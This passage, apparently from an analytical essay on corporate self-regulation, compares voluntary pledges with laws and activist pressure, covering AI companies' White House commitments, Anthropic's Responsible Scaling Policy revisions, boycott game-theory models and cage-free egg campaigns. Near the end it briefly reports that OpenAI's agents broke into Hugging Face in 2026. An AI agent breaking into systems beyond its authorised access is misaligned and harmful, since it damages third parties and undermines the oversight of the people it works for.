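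These are correlations, and the transition measure makes them harder to interpret. Li and Flammer built it from emissions, so a high score partly reflects a company's dependence on fossil fuels, which makes cutting emissions hard and lobbying profitable. The study therefore can't establish that more exposure makes a given company cut less. This may not matter much to a campaigner, since heavy emitters are the companies whose conduct most needs to change.

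The pattern makes sense given who benefits. A flood barrier protects the company that builds it, while a cut in emissions helps everyone a little. Li's *When climate risk rises, firms adapt and lobby instead of transform* stresses time horizons instead. Among the more than 2,000 companies in the study, those that tied executive pay heavily to the share price were more likely to adapt or lobby. Companies with longer horizons were more likely to invest in cutting emissions, and even to lobby for stricter climate policy. Campaigners might therefore get further by pressing for different pay rules than by asking for another climate target, although companies with long horizons may differ in other ways too.

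*We can't rely on corporations to save us from climate change* (Wright and Nyberg, 2018) summarises a second, closer study of five large corporations in Australia between 2005 and 2015. The companies worked in banking, manufacturing, insurance, media and energy, and all publicly promoted their work on climate change.

All five companies went through the same three phases. Senior executives first presented climate change as a business opportunity that would cost nobody anything. Managers then set up projects such as energy savings and "green" products, and collected figures to show that the projects paid. Over time shareholders, the media, politicians and other managers criticised the projects, and the companies wound them back. New chief executives wanted to return to basics, new fossil fuel business came up, and climate work was absorbed into vaguer programmes on "sustainability" and "resilience".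 A senior manager at the insurance company called it "a nice thing to have in good times".

Five companies are too few to establish how often this happens. Wright and Nyberg also studied them during a decade when Australian climate politics reversed, which made retreat easier. But these companies had volunteered to lead, and each adapted by moving away from the goal once it conflicted with profit. In terms of the earlier example, they dropped sound policies that had become costly.

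### Whether companies keep their AI promises

The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, eight more companies in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy), and reporting publicly on what their models can and can't do.

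Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each of the 16 companies' own public documents, up to the end of 2024, and gave the company a point for each indicator the documents showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

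| Group or commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | 74% |
| The other ten companies | 41% |
| Companies that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| Companies that signed in September 2023 | 45% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on securing model weights. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Only two showed that they gave their trust and safety teams real resources or authority, and none met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

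A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish proof. They also have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some commitments were a poor fit for some companies, since several signatories mostly don't develop models and have few weights to protect.

Other features of the scoring inflate the companies' scores. Eight of them made no audio or image models, so in many cases they automatically met the four indicators on labelling AI-generated content, which are worth 13 percentage points of the total. Companies also got credit for things they might have done without signing anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they have done about each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the promise changed anything.

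The chemical industry allows a better test of that, because researchers could compare companies that had made a promise with companies that hadn't. American chemical manufacturers launched the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members promised to follow common codes on pollution and safety. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) used the toxic releases that American factories must report to the government to compare members with non-members between 1987 and 1996, and found that members improved more slowly.

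Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that slowed their progress. King and Lenox thought the lack of penalties mattered. Membership improved a company's reputation whether or not it cleaned up, so a company could leave the work to others. This is the ten-firm problem again, in a programme the industry had set up to solve it. Outsiders could detect the problem only because a law required every factory to publish its releases. No such law covered most of what the AI companies promised the White House.

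### How Anthropic revised its own limits

Anthropic has published every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders can follow how it changes its rules. The first version, from September 2023, consisted largely of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, says the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't get the safeguards ready in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

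The pledge always had exceptions. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection.

Smaller revisions came before the large one. Anthropic (2026) records in its version history that it once finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version set the interval at six months. In May 2025, the month the stricter safeguards first came into use, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company argued that short deadlines led to rushed tests, and stopping skilled employees with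 authorised access may have been unrealistic in the time available. But each change also moved the rule closer to what the company had managed to do.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general pledge to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the more demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It replaced the pledge with promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it can miss without breaking a commitment.

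The new policy still requires delay in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model has shown that it can contain the risk of catastrophe. Neither situation includes a close race against careless rivals, when pausing would hurt the company most.

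### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' replies

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

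Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes a broader case for flexibility in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He objects to the idea that the policy should work like the ropes that tied Odysseus to the mast. He argues that binding promises about a fast-changing technology can commit a company to things that turn out not to help, and that staff then concentrate on meeting the letter of the rule. If crossing a threshold would be burdensome, a company also has a reason to decide that its model hasn't crossed it.

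Karnofsky also gives some of the best evidence for commitments. He believes the old policy led Anthropic to build much stronger defences against people who try to get help with chemical and biological weapons than it would have built otherwise. That work needed many busy teams to cooperate, and a public standard gave them a reason to do so. Missing the standard would have been embarrassing, so it didn't have to be unbreakable to work. This is one insider's judgement, but it suggests that a company's promise can change its conduct while the promise lasts.

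The criticism was partly about trust. A reader commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for that impression, although it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that a company must answer for breaking a promise even when breaking it is right.

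Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return. They also point out that Anthropic largely sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They add that if the underlying problem is competition, the company should be pushing harder for regulation. Still, they came to see the revision more favourably than at first, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

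In terms of the 100 rules, Anthropic presents the old pledge as mistaken, while many critics see a sound rule that had become too burdensome. The policy gives the critics some support, since Anthropic still recommends the stricter safeguards for the whole industry and so hasn't concluded that they are unnecessary. It argues that one company shouldn't bind itself to them alone. That may well be correct, but the argument is about the disadvantage of acting alone, which a company's own policy can't remove. Anthropic similarly suggests that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers.

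The later revisions show flexibility working in both directions. Version 3.1 stated more clearly that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. By July 2026 Anthropic had reached version 3.4, its fourth revision in under five months. It also paused some of its riskier work that summer, even though the old pledge was no longer in place. People who want to know whether it will pause again have to guess how its managers will see the situation.

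### How laws can adapt

Legislators can also write laws that are easier to change, but each way of doing so makes it less certain what the law will require or whether it will last.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. As the date approaches, even a veto player who finds the law too strict may prefer a revised version to no law. The expiry date therefore forces a new bargain, much as a crisis does, and legislators can use what they have learned since the last one.

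The drawback of an expiry date is that a law's opponents only have to wait. Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1994 for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Laws on slow risks are especially vulnerable, because if a law has worked, legislators may see little harm at renewal and conclude that they no longer need it. Companies also have less reason to invest in equipment that will pay off only if the law survives.

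Legislators can instead leave the details to a body that can revise them without a new statute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can change that figure unless the Parliament or the member states object. This flexibility is useful because better hardware and training methods will soon make the figure obsolete.

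Delegation makes the rules less predictable, and courts may decide that an agency has exceeded its authority. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use an old provision of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal, because Congress had not clearly given it that power. Delegation doesn't guarantee speed either. The FDA delayed action on farm antibiotics for decades.

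The EU also relies on private standards bodies to work out what many of the AI Act's requirements mean in practice. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that these bodies have repeatedly fallen behind schedule. Postponing the duties on high-risk systems has given them more time, but companies have had to prepare for the law without knowing exactly how to comply.

Codes of practice are another option. The Commission published one for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, while those that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way. Officials and experts can update a code more easily than a statute, but companies may have a large say in what it contains. Rost reports criticism that the drafting process gave industry better access than civil society groups.

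California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, leaves more of the content to companies. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They may revise it, but they must publish and explain the changes. This gives the public some certainty about the process and much less about the level of safety. The law also covers only the framework that a company publishes to comply with it. Anthropic has a separate framework for meeting its legal duties, as Williams and Freund note, so it can change its more ambitious voluntary policy independently.

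The FDA's approach to medical devices that use AI comes closer to combining flexibility with commitment. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make to a device and how it will test them. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again, but changes outside the plan may need a new review.

This works best when both sides can predict what will change. The FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Most did one narrow task, and none used generative AI. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model, because its developer may not know what the model can do until after training.

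Rost rates how well outsiders can correct AI systems under several such arrangements. The FDA's regime gets "strong" and the EU AI Act gets "adequate". The developers' voluntary commitments get "strained", because developers can correct their own systems but nobody else can make them. These are one analyst's ratings, and frontier models are also harder to oversee than most medical devices, so the commitments being voluntary may not explain the whole difference.

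Governments give up commitment for flexibility too. British ministers quickly set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 without legislation. Within 15 months they had narrowed its mandate and renamed it the AI Security Institute. It tests frontier models before release, but only when developers agree to give it access.

### Laws without enforcement

A law that nobody enforces may constrain companies little more than a voluntary promise does. The AI Act requires each EU member state to name authorities to supervise it by August 2025. By early that year, only three of the 27 had named both required authorities, and Rost reports that 14 had named none at the deadline. The Act also lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. For some years, officials in many member states may know little more about a company's conduct than Wang and colleagues could learn from its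 website.

Official rules can also disappear faster than private promises. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed legal duties on developers, and his successor rescinded it in January 2025. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody formally withdrew the voluntary commitments companies had made to the Biden White House. However, no one was checking whether the companies kept them.

A statute is harder to remove than an executive order. Even if it goes unenforced, campaigners can still use it, because a new government, a better-funded regulator or sometimes a court can begin to apply it without another vote in the legislature. If a company withdraws a promise, campaigners have to persuade it again, and by then its managers know what keeping the promise costs.

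## How outsiders change a company's decision

Campaigners can make a decision more or less attractive to a company's managers, though they can't order the managers to make it. David Baron calls such efforts by activists, charities, customers and employees "private politics" when they bypass legislatures, regulators and courts. The case for targeting companies rather than governments depends on this pressure working often enough to justify the money and effort.

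### When conceding is cheaper than resisting

A company that cares about profit gives in when it expects conceding to cost less than resisting. Suppose a new practice would cost 10 million dollars. Managers will adopt it if they expect a campaign to cost them 15 million in lost sales and departing staff, but they will wait if they expect the campaign to fade after costing them 5 million. Campaigners can therefore raise the cost of resisting or ask for something cheaper, such as the same change by a later date. They also have to convince managers that the campaign will end if the company gives in, since otherwise conceding saves nothing.

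This condition is hard to meet for slow systemic risks. In the ten-firm example, a firm that stops alone loses 4, so activists have to threaten it with more than 4 in damage. They also have to make a threat of that size against each of the other nine. Some firms may give in because they fear being next, but a firm that doubts the activists can run ten campaigns has good reason to hold out.

### Who can raise the cost of resisting

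Customers can take their money elsewhere, and a boycott organises them to do so. Mary-Hunter McDonnell, Brayden King and Sarah Soule followed 300 large American companies between 1993 and 2009. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) reports that they found 210 boycotts, about 22% of which ended with the company giving in. The figure leaves out companies that conceded to a threat before a boycott began, so it probably understates the power of customers. It also counts small and large demands equally. King's earlier research found that companies with weak reputations are the most vulnerable to boycotts, and that boycotts work mainly by threatening a company's reputation. A boycott may therefore succeed even if most customers keep buying.

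Investors can sell their shares, replace directors or propose resolutions at the annual meeting. Almost all the activist resolutions in the same study failed to win a majority, but some companies acted anyway. In 2011 McDonald's shareholders voted down a proposal to replace foam cups, and within two years the chain was using paper ones in its American restaurants. The proportion of companies with a committee on social responsibility rose from about 13% to 28% over the period, and the proportion publishing a report on it rose from almost zero to about 26%. The companies that activists targeted most often were the most likely to take these steps.

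King argues that these small concessions lead to larger ones, because companies rarely abolish the committees and have to hire experts, sometimes former activists, to write the reports. Nike followed this path after years of criticism over sweatshops, adopting a code of conduct for its suppliers' factories in 1999 and setting up a responsibility committee two years later. But the Australian companies that Wright and Nyberg studied also had climate staff and climate reports, and they still cut back their climate work when it conflicted with profit. A committee makes later change easier, but it doesn't make it likely. *Responding to Public and Private Politics* (Reid and Toffel, 2009) similarly found that shareholder pressure made companies more willing to disclose their climate strategies, which is a smaller step than changing them.

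Staff can refuse a task, leave or talk to the press. Their leverage depends on how hard they are to replace. This helps explain why Google's engineers could end the company's part in Project Maven, while few warehouse workers could do anything similar.

Suppliers can refuse to sell a company something it needs. They seldom want to, because they profit from the sale, so campaigners usually have to press them first. The Rainforest Action Network did this when it campaigned against Citigroup, whose loans paid for logging and mining.

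Insurers can charge a company more, demand precautions or refuse cover. This pressure works well for accidents, where an insurer can estimate the loss and trace it to a policyholder, but poorly for slow risks, because nobody can say which company's conduct caused a given part of the harm. Refusing cover may also fail to stop a determined company. Dozens of insurers publicly declined to cover Adani's Carmichael coal mine in Australia, and the mine opened anyway.

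### A campaign as a war of attrition

Both sides lose something every month that a campaign continues. Either side can end it by giving up, but each would rather the other gave up first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

A simplified example shows how long such a contest might last. A campaign costs activists 1 unit a month, and winning is worth 12 to them. The campaign costs the firm 2 a month, and conceding would cost it 48. Both sides know these numbers, and neither discounts the future.

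Either the firm or the activists would give up at once if sure that the other side never would. The contest lasts only if both sides remain uncertain and are indifferent between giving up and continuing. The activists lose 1 by continuing for another month and gain 12 if the firm concedes, so they are indifferent when the firm has a 1 in 12 chance of conceding that month. The firm loses 2 by continuing for another month and avoids losing 48 if the activists quit, so it is indifferent when they have a 1 in 24 chance of quitting that month.

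The firm therefore concedes at a rate of 1/12 a month, and the activists quit at a rate of 1/24 a month. The contest ends at the combined rate of 1/8 a month, so it lasts eight months on average. The firm gives in before the activists quit two-thirds of the time, because its rate is twice theirs.

On average, neither side does better than if it had given up immediately. The activists' two-in-three chance of winning 12 is worth 8, which is what they spend on the campaign. The firm spends 16 on resisting, and its two-in-three chance of paying 48 adds 32, for a total of 48.

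Changing one number at a time produces some odd results:

| Change to the example | Average length in months | Chance that the firm gives in first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 67% |
| Victory is worth 24 to the activists | 12 | 50% |
| Conceding costs the firm 96 | 9.6 | 80% |
| The campaign costs the activists 2 a month | 4.8 | 80% |
| The campaign costs the firm 4 a month | 6 | 50% |

Activists who care more about winning succeed less often, and so do those who hurt the firm more, because how fast each side quits depends on the other side's stakes. A firm that loses 4 a month would concede at once if it still expected the activists to quit at a rate of 1/24. The contest continues only if the activists quit twice as fast.

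### Egorov and Harstad's model

In *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2013), the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad model a fuller version of this contest that includes a government. An activist group, a firm and a regulator can each act at any moment. The firm can reform itself, the activists can start or end a boycott, and the regulator can impose the reform. In the model, reform is permanent whether the firm adopts it or the regulator imposes it.

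The table shows what each player gains or loses per unit of time.

| | No reform and no boycott | During a boycott | After the firm reforms itself | After the regulator imposes reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | 0 | −*a* | *B* | *B* |
| Firm | 0 | −*f* | −*C* | −(*C* + *k*) |
| Regulator | 0 | 0 | *G* | *G* − *q* |

In the model, an endless boycott would cost the firm more (*f*) than reform would (*C*). Official rules cost the firm an extra *k*, because a regulator knows less about the business and may choose a clumsy method. Administering the rules costs the regulator *q*, which is less than the benefit *G*. A boycott damages the firm's reputation as soon as it starts, and the firm may recover part of that loss if the activists give up.

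Without a regulator, the firm concedes during a boycott at the rate *ra*/*B*, where *r* is the rate at which all players discount the future. The activists quit at the rate *r*(*f* − *C*)/(*C* + *L*), where *L* is the reputation the firm recovers if they quit. In the simpler example, a permanent victory is worth *B*/*r* = 12 and permanent reform costs *C*/*r* = 48. If the firm recovers no reputation and the players barely discount the future, the firm concedes at a rate of about 1/12 and the activists quit at a rate of about 1/24.

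A firm may also reform before any boycott starts. Activists gain nothing on average from fighting a boycott, so in this equilibrium they start one only if the launch itself benefits them, for example by raising their standing among supporters. Firms with well-known brands suffer most from a launch and are therefore more likely to reform in advance. After a failed boycott, the firm faces no further threat and never reforms.

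In this setting, activists benefit from the firm's ability to reform itself, because a boycott would otherwise have no purpose. The firm would be better off if it could prove it was unable to change.

### How an active regulator changes the contest

If a regulator is ready to act, the firm has another reason to reform, since reforming voluntarily costs it less than an official rule would. But the regulator also prefers that the firm reform voluntarily, so each waits for the other to act.

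In another simplified example, each month of delay costs the regulator 1, and making a rule costs it 10 more than letting the firm reform, so it is willing to wait if the firm has a 1 in 10 chance of acting each month. The firm saves 1 for each month it delays, and a rule would cost it 15 more than its own reform, so it is willing to wait if the monthly chance of regulation is 1 in 15. The two rates add up to 1/6, so reform by either side takes six months on average. The firm acts first three times in five.

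If the firm couldn't reform itself, the regulator would act immediately and pay 10 in administrative costs. Because the firm can, the regulator makes a rule only two times in five and pays 4 on average. It saves 6 but loses 6 through six months of delay, so it is no better off. Activists are worse off, because the delay harms them too but they get none of the administrative saving. The firm gains the full 15. In the published version of the paper (Egorov and Harstad 2017), self-regulation also saves administrative costs but causes delays.

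In the full model, the firm reforms itself at the rate *r*(*G* − *q*)/*q*, which depends only on the regulator's costs, so a boycott doesn't change it. Before a boycott begins, the activists' next move also affects the regulator's rate. After a boycott has ended, the regulator acts at the rate *rC*/*k*. Activists start boycotts to make the regulator act faster.

| | No active regulator | Active regulator |
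|---|---|---|
| What a boycott makes more likely | The firm reforms itself | The regulator imposes reform |
| Why the firm reforms itself | To prevent or end a boycott | To prevent regulation |
| Who gains because the firm can reform itself | Activists | The firm |

Boycotts are also shorter and less likely to succeed when a regulator is active. Activists give up sooner because the government may still act afterwards.

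One weak step in this argument is the regulator's response to a boycott. The regulator in the model gains nothing by responding. It acts faster only because the activists would otherwise have no reason to continue the boycott, which the equilibrium requires. Real officials may respond because a boycott shows them that voters care, but the model leaves that out.

The model's assumptions also make both channels look easier than they are for a slow systemic risk. Companies can reverse a reform, as Tyson's antibiotics pledge shows, but the model treats reform as permanent. The main model has only one firm, so it leaves out rivals that continue the harmful practice. Egorov and Harstad leave competition between firms and lobbying of the regulator to later research. Their regulator can act alone, whereas most laws need the consent of several veto players.

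The contrast between the two cases still helps campaigners choose whom to press. When a government cannot act, the situation resembles the case without a regulator, where pressing companies has a clear benefit. When officials are close to acting, a company's offer to reform itself may mainly delay them. Campaigners may also accept the offer too readily. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) found that modest voluntary programmes weakened environmental activists' demands for stricter rules when nearly the whole industry joined.

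Pressing companies can still make sense when a regulator exists, because the regulator may side with the industry. *Activists versus Captured Regulators* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2013) models activists who know less than the regulator but aren't swayed by money. Although their campaigns waste resources, these activists can make society better off by keeping a captured regulator in check.

### Shell, Citigroup and Nestlé

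Egorov and Harstad discuss three campaigns that ended very differently. In 1995 Greenpeace occupied the Brent Spar, an old oil storage platform that Shell planned to sink in the Atlantic. The British government had approved the plan, so Greenpeace had little hope of stopping it through the regulator. Television showed Shell using water cannons against activists who tried to land. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40%, and the company gave in after two months.

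Shell could afford to concede. Disposing of one platform another way cost tens of millions of pounds, but the company didn't have to produce any less oil. Drivers could also punish Shell easily by buying their petrol elsewhere. Greenpeace later apologised for overestimating how much oil remained in the platform, so a campaign can evidently win without being right about the harm.

The Rainforest Action Network's campaign against Citigroup, which ran from 2000 to 2004, succeeded partly because of a scandal unrelated to the campaign. Students cut up their Citibank cards at Columbia University, and activists picketed senior executives' homes. According to Egorov and Harstad, the network had almost given up when the collapse of Enron, an energy company with ties to Citigroup, damaged the bank's reputation. Citigroup then had more reason to repair its name, and it agreed to environmental limits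 on its lending.

Campaigners against Nestlé were less successful. During the 1980s and 1990s, they boycotted the company in several countries over its marketing of infant formula to mothers. Several times, they stopped the boycott when Nestlé made small concessions and restarted it when the company went back on them. Governments eventually intervened, and in 2003 India effectively banned Nestlé from promoting formula and feeding bottles.

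The model predicts only probabilities, so all three outcomes are consistent with it and these cases are weak evidence for it. Egorov and Harstad suggest a more specific explanation in LSE's *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive* (2018). If rivals sell close substitutes, customers can easily join a boycott, and a firm with thin profit margins suffers more from losing them. Boycotts should therefore be more common and more successful in competitive industries, while regulators settle disputes in concentrated ones. They give the example of the American airline market, where four airlines dominate and calls for a boycott rarely lead to one.

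This summary of the published model reverses an odd result in the earlier version, in which a boycott that hurt the firm more was less likely to succeed. The new prediction is more plausible, but the change between versions is a reason not to rely heavily on either. The cases also offer mixed support. Shell and Citigroup both sold products that customers could easily replace, yet Citigroup held out for almost four years.

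### Cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups have used private politics more systematically than almost anyone else. From about 2015 they asked restaurants, hotels, food manufacturers and grocers to stop buying eggs from caged hens. They set each company a deadline several years away and targeted those that refused with protests and hostile publicity. Once a few large buyers had agreed, campaigners could tell the next company that its competitors had already done so.

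Companies around the world have made more than two thousand such pledges. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of groups that runs many of the campaigns, reports that companies have fulfilled roughly nine in ten of the pledges whose deadlines have passed. That figure comes from the campaigners and relies partly on what companies tell them. It also ignores how many eggs each pledge covers, so a small restaurant chain's pledge counts as much as a supermarket's. Several of the largest American grocers have loosened or delayed their targets.

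Around one in eight American laying hens lived outside cages in 2016, and around two in five did by 2024. Companies' pledges to use or sell only cage-free eggs explain only part of the increase, because California and several other states also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. The laws and the pledges probably reinforced each other, since producers had more reason to rebuild their barns if they expected both.

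Progress through the European Union's institutions has been slower. An EU law of 1999 banned the barest cages from 2012 but still allowed larger ones with perches and nests. A petition with about 1.4 million signatures then asked for an end to all cages. In June 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a law by the end of 2023 but missed that date. Meanwhile, companies in Europe kept carrying out their pledges. On this issue, campaigners got more from pressing companies than from waiting for a new EU law.

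The success of cage-free egg campaigns may not carry over to slow systemic risks. A cage-free egg costs a little more, and a restaurant can absorb the difference or pass it on to customers. Each company that switches improves the lives of the hens that supply it, even if its rivals don't switch. If half the companies switch, campaigners get about half of what they wanted. But a company that gives up a profitable use of AI may lose that business to a competitor, which would leave society no safer.

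### Hearings and protests in the oil industry

*Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics* (Hiatt, Grandy and Lee, 2015) compares the two channels on the same issue and the same firms, 748 listed American oil and gas companies, from 1982 to 2010. It measures public politics by how often climate activists testified at congressional hearings on climate change, and private politics by the number of climate protests against oil and gas companies that newspapers reported.

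Hiatt and colleagues then looked at three possible responses. A company could inject carbon dioxide into old wells, which pushes out more oil and leaves some of the gas underground. It could also join an association concerned with climate change, or issue press releases that presented its record in a good light. They treat joining an association as largely symbolic, because most of the associations set no standards for their members.

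A rise of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in the number of activists who testified was associated with companies being 75% more likely to choose carbon dioxide injection over other ways of extracting the remaining oil. Testimony had no effect on the associations companies joined or the press releases they issued.

Protests had the opposite pattern. A similar increase in protests made companies 3% more likely to join another climate association and 5% more likely to issue a favourable press release, but it didn't lead them to inject more carbon dioxide. From 1999 to 2010, the years with lobbying data, companies that faced more protests also spent more on lobbying and political donations.

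None of the hearings produced a law. Hiatt and colleagues conclude that the threat of regulation was enough to change what companies did, perhaps because managers hoped to make a law unnecessary or to shape its content. A law could raise the industry's costs for decades, whereas a protest threatens a company's image for a while and a press release may be an adequate response.

In the oil industry, protests and testimony also weakened each other's effects. Testimony had less effect on practice when a company also faced protests, and protests drew fewer symbolic responses when activists were testifying. Hiatt and colleagues had expected protests to make companies more willing to deal with moderate activists, as happened when the office supplier Staples faced protests by the Rainforest Action Network and chose to negotiate with the less confrontational Environmental Defense Fund. The researchers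 suggest that oil company managers were dividing their attention between an immediate threat and a distant one, but they couldn't test this.

The change in practice did less for the climate than the 75% figure implies. Only 43 of the companies ever used carbon dioxide injection. The method produces more oil, and most of the gas that American companies injected in those years came from natural underground deposits, where it was doing no harm. The method was far less profitable than the alternatives, so choosing it did cost the companies money. But they seem to have picked the response that would look best to Congress without changing their main business.

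The statistical result is also open to doubt, because the number of activist witnesses in a given year is the same for every company. Anything else that made climate policy more prominent that year could have produced the same pattern. The result held when Hiatt and colleagues allowed for oil prices, subsidies and which party controlled Congress, but other factors could still explain it. The study is still useful evidence against a simple version of the access premise. The companies responded to protesters more with words than with changes in practice, and the more costly response came when activists worked through Congress.

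### Which levers reach AI developers

Ordinary customers may have some leverage over AI developers, because chatbots are close substitutes and people can switch between them in minutes. That leverage is limited because much of the revenue comes from businesses that have built a model into their own products and can't switch so easily. A slow risk also gives customers little to react to. Someone who worries about humanity's gradual loss of influence has no reason to think that one company's chatbot contributes to it much more than another's.

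One very large customer, the US military, has pressed a developer to loosen its limits. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies then signed a letter urging their employers to resist similar pressure. OpenAI and Google were reportedly already negotiating to accept the terms Anthropic had rejected. A developer that holds to a limit can lose a customer to a rival, which costs the company revenue and makes the limit less useful to everyone else.

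Investors have fewer ways to influence AI developers than they do McDonald's. OpenAI and Anthropic grew as private companies, so outsiders couldn't buy a few shares and propose a resolution. The founders of Google and Meta hold most of the votes at their companies. Suppliers of chips and computing power could stop a developer quickly, but they earn money by selling more of both. Insurers have mostly tried to exclude AI from their policies. This leaves a developer to bear its own losses, which may make it more careful about accidents, but most of the harm from a slow risk falls on others.

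Staff probably have the most leverage, because few people can train frontier models and rivals compete to hire them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The employees had more power than the board that formally controlled the company, but they used it to restore an executive, and many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. Staff pressure reduces a risk only if staff want to reduce it enough to accept the personal sacrifice.

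On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), it had 1,134 signatures on the first day from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller companies. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

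The employees who signed the letter had the most leverage inside the companies, but they chose to press a government. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), and didn't ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these tools would make a slowdown possible if it ever became necessary.

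OpenAI supported the letter. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the company said the world might someday need to pace AI development, and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman told a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But he attributed OpenAI's pause in training to the Hugging Face breach, and nothing suggests that the letter caused it.

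Executives could sign the letter because it required so little of their companies. A developer gives up almost nothing by helping to design tools for a possible slowdown, and, as in the ten-firm example, a limit that bound every developer wouldn't put any of them behind. Staff may therefore have the most influence if they ask their employer to support a specific binding rule and check whether its lobbyists support it too.

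## How much of the problem a few companies control

A company that slows down alone may simply hand its work to a rival. How much a partial limit achieves depends on its coverage, meaning the share of a harmful activity it applies to, and on leakage, the part of the restricted activity that moves to actors or places outside it:

fall in the total = coverage × cut made by those covered × (1 − leakage)

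Suppose the firms that carry out 80 of every 100 units of an activity agree to halve their own share, a cut of 40 units. If other firms take up 60% of what was cut, or 24 units, the total falls by only 16 units. The table shows the results with different numbers.

| Coverage | Cut by those covered | Leakage | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| 90% | 50% | 60% | 18% |
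| 80% | 50% | 30% | 28% |
| 30% | 100% | 90% | 3% |
| 80% | 50% | 110% | −4% |

In this example, campaigners would gain far more by halving leakage than by signing up half of the remaining firms. The total rises in the last row, which can happen if the replacements do more damage per sale than the firms that held back.

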